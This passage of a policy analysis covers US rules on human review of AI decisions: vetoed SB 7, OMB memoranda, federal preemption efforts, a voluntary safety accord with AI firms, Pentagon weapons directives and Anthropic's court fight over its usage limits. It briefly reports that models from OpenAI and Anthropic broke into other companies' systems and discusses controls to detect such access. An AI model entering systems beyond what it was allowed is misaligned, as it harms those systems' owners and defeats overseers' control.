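California's legislature tried to protect workers more directly in 2025, when it passed SB 7, which supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relied primarily on one would have needed a human reviewer to examine its output and gather other relevant information, such as personnel files or managers' views. Employers would have had to notify job applicants that they used such a system, but applicants would not have had the same right to a human reviewer.

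Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. He objected that its notice requirements were unfocused and its restrictions too broad, and pointed to the privacy agency's new rules as a partial answer. SB 7 would have required a person to take part in a dismissal decision before it took effect, while the agency's rules can leave a worker with an appeal after she has lost her job. The bill would have changed little for the 280 applicants. Like the agency's rules, it placed duties on employers, so a vendor selling a general-purpose agent would have had no duty to make its rankings easier to review.

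Other state laws do regulate developers. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to companies that build the most advanced models and variously require safety frameworks, incident reports or independent audits. Like the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, they concern how a company manages severe dangers and don't require a person to review an agent's individual decisions.

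## The United States federal shift since 2025

Since January 2025, the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, which could override even good state laws requiring human review. It has also rewritten the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Agencies must still provide human oversight and appeals when they use AI for important decisions, but the administration has proposed no similar duty for private companies and objects to many of the duties that states have created.

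### The order that Trump revoked

President Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, mostly instructed federal agencies. It also required developers to evaluate their models before release and share the results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). Three days later he signed a replacement order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

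The revocation of Biden's order affected human oversight less than its prominence suggests. The order didn't give rejected job applicants a right to a human reviewer or create a general duty for companies to supervise their AI. Its main contribution to oversight was M-24-10, a memorandum in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to manage the AI they use. M-24-10 remained in effect for more than two months after the revocation, until OMB replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025.

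### Human oversight inside federal agencies

OMB's 2024 memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Under the definition quoted by ML Strategies, AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. OMB's 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, merged the rights and safety categories into a single "high-impact" category.

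| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Agencies must identify decisions and actions that AI may not take without human oversight | Agencies must train staff and provide safeguards for human intervention, including fail-safes |
| Adverse decisions | Notice, timely human review and appeal | Timely human review and appeal |
| Choosing a human instead | Agencies must offer an opt-out | No equivalent duty |
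| Discrimination | Agencies must monitor and mitigate it, or stop using the AI | No separate duty |
| Failure to comply | Agencies must stop, or obtain an extension or waiver | Agencies must stop or pause, or publish a waiver with reasons |

The 2024 entries draw on summaries in National Law Review and Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*. The 2025 entries draw on Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* and Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, which covers federal health agencies.

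M-25-21 kept some of the previous administration's safeguards, although the current administration calls its predecessor's policy an attempt to "paralyze" the industry. Agencies must have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs badly, and must stop using it if they can't adequately reduce its risks. People harmed by a decision can still ask for a human to review it.

Losing the opt-out matters most when a mistake is hard to undo. Suppose an agency uses an agent to assess claims for disability benefits. Under M-24-10, a claimant who distrusted the agent could have asked for a human before any decision. Under M-25-21 she can appeal, but she may go without money while she waits. She also has to find out that AI was involved, which is harder now that M-25-21 doesn't list notice of an adverse decision as a separate duty.

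The older memorandum also suited AI agents better in one respect, because it required agencies to identify "decisions or actions" that AI could not take alone. An agency would have had to decide in advance whether an AI agent could, for example, close a claim or only recommend closing it. This requirement resembles the escalation conditions that Baum and colleagues propose. M-25-21 gives agencies more freedom to choose safeguards, so an agency in a hurry may choose weak ones.

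Both memoranda reach general-purpose agents fairly well because they classify AI by how an agency uses it, not the purpose for which the vendor sold it. But the phrase "principal basis" leaves a gap, because an agency could say that the agent only summarised a claim and a caseworker decided it. Colorado's "materially influence" test would be harder to avoid this way. The memoranda also exclude national security systems, so they do not govern the weapons at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

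#### Why the safeguards survived

In a March 2025 letter, a coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2025) urged the administration to keep the safeguards in M-24-10. The coalition pointed out that Trump had established the predecessors of those safeguards in his first term. OMB's new memorandum also cites a first-term order on trustworthy AI in government as one of its foundations.

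The safeguards were easier to keep because of this history and because they bind the government rather than the industry. A technology company loses little if a benefits office has to employ reviewers, and it may gain, because officials are more likely to buy AI if someone can catch its mistakes.

#### Waivers and compliance

M-24-10 gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt the minimum practices, stop using the AI, or obtain a waiver or a one-year extension. M-25-21 then gave agencies 365 days to document their compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, which put the new deadline in April 2026. An agency could therefore have had about sixteen months beyond the original deadline to show that a difficult system met the minimum practices.

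Agencies must report waivers to OMB and publish them with a justification, along with a yearly inventory of how they use AI. Publication can discourage waivers, since an agency may not want to explain in public why benefit claimants can't have a human reviewer. But an agency's own chief AI officer can grant a waiver without an outside regulator's approval.

An inventory is also weak evidence of compliance. It can show that an agency reports having a reviewer for a system, but not how long the reviewer spends on each claim or how often she changes the result. The disputes over human review at Uber and Cigna depend on details like these. OMB describes M-25-21 as implementing a policy of public trust, so it would make sense for OMB to require agencies to publish how often reviewers overturn the AI.

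### Bank models

Guidance issued by bank regulators in 2011 asks banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people with enough influence to get a model changed. These people examine the model as a whole and need not review individual loans.

The regulators' 2026 guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, reportedly leaves generative and agentic AI out of scope. If so, it would cover a conventional credit-scoring model but not an agent that reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends a refusal, even though the agent is harder to check. Regulators may have good reasons to wait before writing rules for a technology that changes every few months. An exclusion would not free a bank from other law, including its duty to tell applicants why it refused them credit, but it would remove the most obvious reason to have the agent independently tested before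 lending staff rely on it.

### The moratorium and the defence bill

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop state AI laws in 2025, through a moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, explains that a moratorium differs from preemption because it only suspends the states' authority for a period, and Congress need not put anything in its place.

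The House version of the moratorium on state AI laws would have lasted ten years and exempted only criminal laws. Senator Ted Cruz's version dropped that exemption. After the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied the moratorium more closely to money from BEAD, a federal broadband programme. The bill added $500 million to the programme, but the Center for American Progress thought states that kept their AI laws would probably have risked their share of the full $42.5 billion. A compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn would have shortened the moratorium to five years, but she turned against it. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

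This proposal would have done more damage to human-review laws than any other federal proposal. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI, including existing laws, while sparing those that "facilitate" it. Its definitions might have covered almost any computer program. A right to have a human reconsider an automated rejection plainly regulates automated decisions, so Colorado's and California's rules would have been unenforceable, as would California's provisions on insurers' software. Arizona's requirement that a medical director review each denial might have survived because it doesn't mention software.

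The Senate vote to remove the moratorium makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, attributes the measure's defeat largely to poor drafting and the awkward procedure for budget bills. Some senators who voted for removal would probably have supported a better-written version.

The next attempt came that November, when House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump endorsed the idea the next day. Duball reports in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* that two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed it, along with Democrats in Congress. A bill outside the special budget procedure usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters had to win over several Democrats.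 The attempt failed, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order.

### Executive Order 14365

The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs federal agencies to put pressure on states in several ways:

- The attorney general sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department identifies "onerous" state laws and makes the states that have them ineligible for BEAD money left over after building networks, as far as federal law allows.
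- Other agencies consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when the federal ban on deceptive practices displaces state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs.

The order also tells two White House advisers to draft a law for Congress. The draft must not propose preempting state laws on child safety, most state laws on data centres, or state laws on the states' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions limit only the draft law, although The Next Web describes them as exemptions from preemption in general. Nothing in the order prevents the task force from suing over a state child safety law.

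The order has no general carve-out for human review, though its carve-out for states' own use of AI would cover a rule on how, for example, a state benefits office uses an agent. Human review isn't one of the order's main targets either. The order criticizes Colorado's original ban on algorithmic discrimination, on the ground that it may force models to produce false results, and laws that compel companies to disclose information. A duty to let a person reconsider a rejection doesn't require any change to the model's output. Colorado's duties to give notice and explain decisions are easier to attack, because a company can at least argue that they compel speech.

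#### What an executive order can do to a state law

An executive order can't repeal or suspend a state statute. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, but Congress writes that law, and agencies can override state rules only with powers Congress has given them. Companies have to obey a state law until a court blocks it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

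The president can tell the Justice Department to sue on the grounds that a state law unconstitutionally interferes with interstate trade, conflicts with existing federal rules, or is otherwise unlawful. Danielle Davis of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, quoted by Duball, finds this unusual because the department normally enforces a standard that Congress has set, whereas here it would be "using litigation to create one". The task force's best result so far is in Colorado, where it joined xAI's lawsuit against an act that the legislature has since replaced.

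Lawsuits are a slow way to remove many laws. Jung (2026), who favours federal regulation of AI, notes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that each suit deals with one law and that the challenger must prove it unconstitutional. He adds that the department relied on a private company to bring the Colorado case and would have more difficulty on its own. A rule requiring a clinician to review insurance denials would be a poor target, because states have long regulated both insurance and medicine.

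The funding conditions may be a greater threat to human review. The order lets agencies ask a state with an existing AI law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving a grant. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's human-review duties, and patients in California depend on state regulators to enforce the law on insurers' software. If either state signed such an agreement, its law would remain in effect, but companies could ignore it with little risk. A law that lets people sue would be much harder to suspend in this way.

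So far the administration has carried out the order slowly. Jung reports that only the Justice Department met its deadline, setting up the task force on 9 January 2026. The Commerce Department appears not to have published its list of burdensome laws. Jung wrote in June that the department had yet to publish it, and MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) also says that the department missed its deadline. The Next Web, however, reported in April that the department published the list in March. Without the list, the main funding condition has nothing to apply to, and the Communications Commission's deadline doesn't start.

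In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the statement described a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC is right, its argument concerns laws that would make a model's output deceptive, and requiring human review seems unlikely to do that.

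#### Pressure without a lawsuit

The threat of losing money can affect lawmakers even if nobody carries it out. MultiState reports that the threat led Virginia's legislators to hold back on AI bills in 2026.

The White House intervened directly against a Utah bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety and child-protection plans. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed the bill, and a House committee approved it unanimously. On 12 February the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a letter calling the bill "unfixable", and it died. The Next Web reports that officials had also urged Fiefia in several conversations not to move the bill forward, without suggesting changes that would make it acceptable.

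Yet Utah passed its law on insurers the same year, which requires a health professional to use independent judgement. The contrast fits the rest of the administration's campaign, which has focused on rules for AI developers and on discrimination. Human review of individual decisions has drawn much less federal opposition.

### From a broad ban to narrower bills

In March 2026 the administration went back to Congress with a legislative framework that calls for preempting state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" (White House, 2026). Human review of automated decisions is not among the framework's seven main topics. Preemption could therefore remove rights to human review under state law, and the framework does not call for federal rights to replace them.

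The framework doesn't define "undue burden." An employer might say that reviewing every rejected application on request is an undue burden, while a state might answer that the employer chose to reject thousands of people automatically. Congress would have to decide between them.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. It would preempt some state laws for three years and put several existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

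The preemption is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It covers state regulation "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development". Jung notes that the draft does not preempt laws of general applicability or laws that apply after deployment, including those on the "use of any artificial intelligence system, product, or service". Laws that require human review when an insurer uses AI to refuse treatment or an employer uses it to rank applicants should therefore survive.

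More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states still opposed the draft. In a letter described in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*, they argued that technology companies would use the provision in court against laws it was never meant to cover. Their fear seems exaggerated for clinician-review laws, which don't regulate model development, but it is more reasonable for duties that support human review indirectly. Colorado, for example, requires some developers to tell their customers about a product's limitations, which a reviewer needs to know. A developer could argue that this requirement regulates model development, though a court might well treat it as a rule about offering a product for sale.

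Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It expressly preserves state rules for deployers and users. In November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people better than the federal law does.

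| Proposal | Clinician-review laws | Colorado's and California's human-review rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Would suspend provisions on software, but perhaps not general duties of clinicians | Would suspend them for five or ten years |
| Executive Order 14365 | Displaces none; permits lawsuits and funding conditions | Displaces none; permits lawsuits and funding conditions |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Could displace any that Congress finds unduly burdensome | Could displace any that Congress finds unduly burdensome |
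| Draft Great American AI Act | Would keep them | Would keep them, with some doubt about developers' duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Would keep them | Would keep them, unless courts read "developer" broadly |

The doubt about the word "developer" matters for general-purpose agents because a company that uses one may do some of a developer's work. A furniture company might write detailed instructions for its hiring agent, connect it to the personnel database and test it on old applications. If a court called the company a developer, it might escape some state duties that Congress meant to preserve. The bill's protection for rules on users should prevent this, but Congress could remove the doubt by saying that a company doesn't become a developer by configuring a product for its own use.

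### One national standard or fifty

Supporters of preemption argue first that the United States is in a race with adversaries and that, to win, its companies must be, in the executive order's words, "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". They also argue that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups that can't afford a lawyer in every state. One state's rules can also affect products sold elsewhere, because a company that sells one product nationally may have to design it for the strictest state. David Sacks, who was then Trump's AI adviser, called the result "a patchwork of regulation that's difficult for our innovators to comply with".

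Many supporters of the federal shift don't object to every rule. The America First Policy Institute, a group close to Trump, wants a federal framework to distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from what it calls "Colorado-style ideological mandates". On this view, a light national standard would protect people even in states that have passed no law, and would spare companies from rules that supporters believe make AI less truthful.

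The rules on human review give these supporters a fairly good example. California and Colorado use different tests for when a manager's own review takes an agent's ranking out of the rules' scope. A company that hires in both states must understand both tests, and applicants probably do not benefit from the difference.

States reply that proposals to preempt their rules seldom put national ones in their place. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state protections without creating federal ones. The 200 state lawmakers made the same complaint about the Great American AI Act and compared it to the failure to regulate social media. The Center for American Progress adds that technology companies that complain about a patchwork of state laws have often opposed federal privacy bills that would have replaced it.

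States also argue that they can respond faster and learn from one another. They introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145, according to The Next Web. Most of the enacted laws create study committees or contain no duties for companies, according to MultiState. The Next Web also reports that 36 attorneys general from both parties have asked Congress not to preempt state AI laws. Spencer Cox, Utah's Republican governor, wants states to keep the power to regulate AI.

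The case for a national standard is strongest for model development. A company trains one model and sells it everywhere, so fifty different testing rules would be wasteful, and a dangerous model is a national problem. The case is much weaker for human review, because insurers and employers already follow different laws in each state, and a company can give applicants in Denver a human reviewer without changing how the agent works in Dallas. The reviewer would cost about the same under a national rule that gave people the same right.

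Congress could also settle much of the argument by setting a federal minimum. Every company would then have to offer at least a basic human review, and states could require more. This would disappoint companies that want identical rules everywhere. Courts would also have to decide which law protects people better, which isn't always obvious. For example, California lets some people opt out of an automated decision, whereas Colorado gives them a more demanding review afterwards.

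### Where matters stand in December 2026

No federal statute overrides a state human-review law. In late November, Broadband Breakfast described the main federal attempts of the previous year as an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. Colorado's new, weaker act is the clearest change in a state's law since the federal campaign began, but the state's legislators had wanted to rewrite the original long before the Justice Department joined the case.

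Smith (2026) reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. They can block the broad preemption that Trump wants, but they will have much more trouble passing a strong federal standard, because Trump can veto it and they would usually need 60 votes in the Senate. A narrow bargain over developers of advanced models is possible, and the FRONTIER Act may become its basis. Such a bargain would probably leave human review to the states.

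Some members of Congress also want federal human-review rules. The Protecting Patients From Automated Denials Act, listed in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), would bar Medicare Advantage plans from denying prior authorisation on the basis of AI output unless a qualified physician reviewed the decision. The physician would have to attest that they used independent medical judgement, and the government could audit the plan's AI. A physician could easily sign the attestation without reading the file, but could be held personally responsible if it were false, which may encourage more care than a general duty on the insurer would. By August the bill had been introduced but had not advanced.

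### Voluntary commitments

In 2026 the administration also began asking AI companies for safety commitments. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for government access to new models. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that developers would voluntarily give the government up to thirty days of access to a model before release. The revoked Biden order had required developers to share their safety findings, so the administration has returned to part of that order's aim, but without requiring developers to take part.

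Pressure grew after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

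The accord is a single page of text with a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and the company ensures that its models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
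3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers and receives their reports.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but the companies made their commitments without waiting for them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies are accepting responsibility.

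On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force added dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to convene its independent board committee. The companies and the task force set no date for auditors to finish their work, and a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December.

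#### Whether the accord puts a person in charge of an agent

None of the four layers requires a human to supervise, approve or reverse what an agent does for a customer. The first comes closest because it covers deployment as well as training. In its December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said that the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A company might meet this commitment with software that monitors its agents and blocks suspicious connections, without a person seeing any individual action.

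The accord aims to prevent behaviour such as a hiring agent entering another company's database to look up an applicant. But an agent that uses only the files its customer gave it could still reject 280 people for poor reasons. Because it hadn't entered any system unexpectedly, the auditor could find every control in order, and the applicants would have nobody to ask for a review. A user whose flat-hunting agent pays the wrong deposit would be in a similar position.

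The accord resembles the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which also asks companies to make particular people responsible for severe risks. Unlike the accord, the EU's code is backed by legal duties. An American company that hired no auditor would break only a promise, although the FTC might conceivably treat a false public statement about its safety controls as deceptive.

If Congress turned the accord into law, the law would regulate auditing and risk management inside a handful of AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would displace state rules for developers on similar subjects. Developers' auditing and risk management overlap little with the duties of insurers, employers and landlords, so even a binding accord would give Congress little reason to remove the states' human-review laws.

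## Human judgment over weapons and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The White House's rules on agencies' use of AI exclude national security systems, so a separate policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, governs AI in weapons. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive mainly requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

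### Why the directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

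The directive sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, whereas a rule requiring a human in the loop for every strike would ban them. People can exercise their judgment earlier, when they design the weapon, choose where and when to use it, and activate it. The weapon must keep to a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for input. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any enemy tank it finds in a certain valley within the next hour. She has judged the valley and the hour suitable, but nobody has judged whether to attack a particular tank.

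The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the 2023 text a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. According to the think tank CNAS (2023), the phrase has been central to the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, so changing it would have been significant. Some flexibility is justified, since nobody could approve each shot against a salvo of incoming missiles. But the department also decides for itself when the level of judgment is too low.

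### Senior review and its exceptions

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are in both groups. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for appropriate human judgment, that operators can readily understand the controls and deactivate functions, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms or targets can require a new review.

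Four groups of weapons don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same limit on targets;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

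The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, when a military would most want to field a weapon it hasn't fully tested. The directive binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to law enforcement and border control.

### How far the directive reaches a general-purpose model

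A language model that summarises intelligence reports is not a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover it. If the military connects the model to a weapon, the directive's requirements depend on what the model does in that weapon. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if it finds potential targets, alerts an operator to them and ranks those already selected, as long as the operator keeps control over selection.

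An agent could therefore propose 300 targets to an officer who approves them one by one, and the weapon would need no senior review. The duty to allow for appropriate judgment would still apply, but the directive sets no minimum time per target. Automation bias is as much a danger here as in the furniture company's hiring, and its consequences are far worse.

The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, although hacking is among the military tasks for which a general-purpose agent needs the least additional equipment. It doesn't cover mass surveillance either, because surveillance isn't a use of force. The department's ethical principles, which the directive applies to AI in weapons, are hard to apply to general-purpose models because they require AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses. Taken seriously, this would require the department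 to test a model separately for choosing targets, even if it had performed well at writing reports.

### What Congress has added

The main provisions Congress enacted in 2023 and 2024 let the department decide what the directive says. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The following year's act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

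That second act also makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This comes closer to requiring a human in the loop than anything in Directive 3000.09, but it is a statement of policy with no penalty attached. A 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred federal spending on launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but it didn't pass.

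### How a contract term became a national security case

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed. Anthropic relaxed its usage policy for military customers to permit work such as offensive cyber operations, but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses".

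Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but not those two. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not been written for the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

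Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

### Two rulings on two designations

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
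|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law describes | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2–1 |
| Constitutional finding | Unlawful retaliation and denial of due process | No violation |

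In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence slim. Its entire rationale, set out in a four-page memorandum, was that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic had shown, without rebuttal, that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

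The remaining claim was that the department could no longer trust Anthropic, which the memorandum tied to the company's statements in the press. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum, emailed Amodei about a draft contract the day after the formal designation and said, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and added that the department remained free to choose another vendor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

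The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to pause the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the court's September opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

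The main dispute was whether a company can be a supply-chain risk without intending harm. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes the majority's reasoning, though CCIA supported Anthropic in the case. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, for good or bad reasons, and so considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department finds unreasonable.

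Henderson's reading of the statute seems better than the majority's. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions, and an openly negotiated contract term fits poorly with those. The majority does have a point about motive, since a commander who loses a tool in battle is just as badly off if the supplier meant well.

The government argued in September that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The statutes' different wording could explain different results, because "subvert" suggests bad intent more strongly than "manipulate", but the wording doesn't explain the disagreement over the Constitution. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was the real reason for the government's actions, while the headline of Reason's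 *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026) attributes the designation to the company's refusal to accept contract terms.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In the most recent assessment, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November), Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the September ruling stands in the meantime.

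### Should a vendor decide how the military uses AI?

The government's strongest argument is that the elected president and Congress should decide how the country fights, rather than an unelected company such as Anthropic. If every supplier could attach its own moral conditions, the military would have to plan operations around the views of several companies, and those views might change with their management. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

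A declaration by Michael gives this argument some support. He stated that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two bans. A commander under attack should not have to wait for a software company's approval. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had publicly acknowledged that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

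The argument is a good reason for the department to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker one for labeling Anthropic a security risk. Anthropic's lawyer made this point in court, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. A manufacturer that won't sell its product for a use it considers unsafe isn't making military policy, at least while the customer can buy elsewhere.

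The best argument on Anthropic's side is that "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after a review that the deputy secretary can waive, and the department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. A future secretary could delete the phrase about human judgment and notify the defence committees up to 30 days later. A use that the directive forbids today might then be lawful and within the contract, even though the model was no more reliable.

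A company can rewrite its usage policy as easily as the department can rewrite its directive, and for worse reasons, such as keeping a large customer. A written contract is harder for either side to change alone, and it can coexist with the directive. A contract that banned autonomous warfare would have constrained the department even if it had weakened the directive, and the directive would still have applied if Anthropic had given in.

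### Who can impose oversight when the customer is the state

Anthropic would have had difficulty enforcing its terms even if the department had accepted them. The company can't see the department's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. If an officer had used Claude to select targets for an autonomous weapon, Anthropic might have learned of it only from a leak. The restrictions would have depended on the department's willingness to honour them, much as the directive does.

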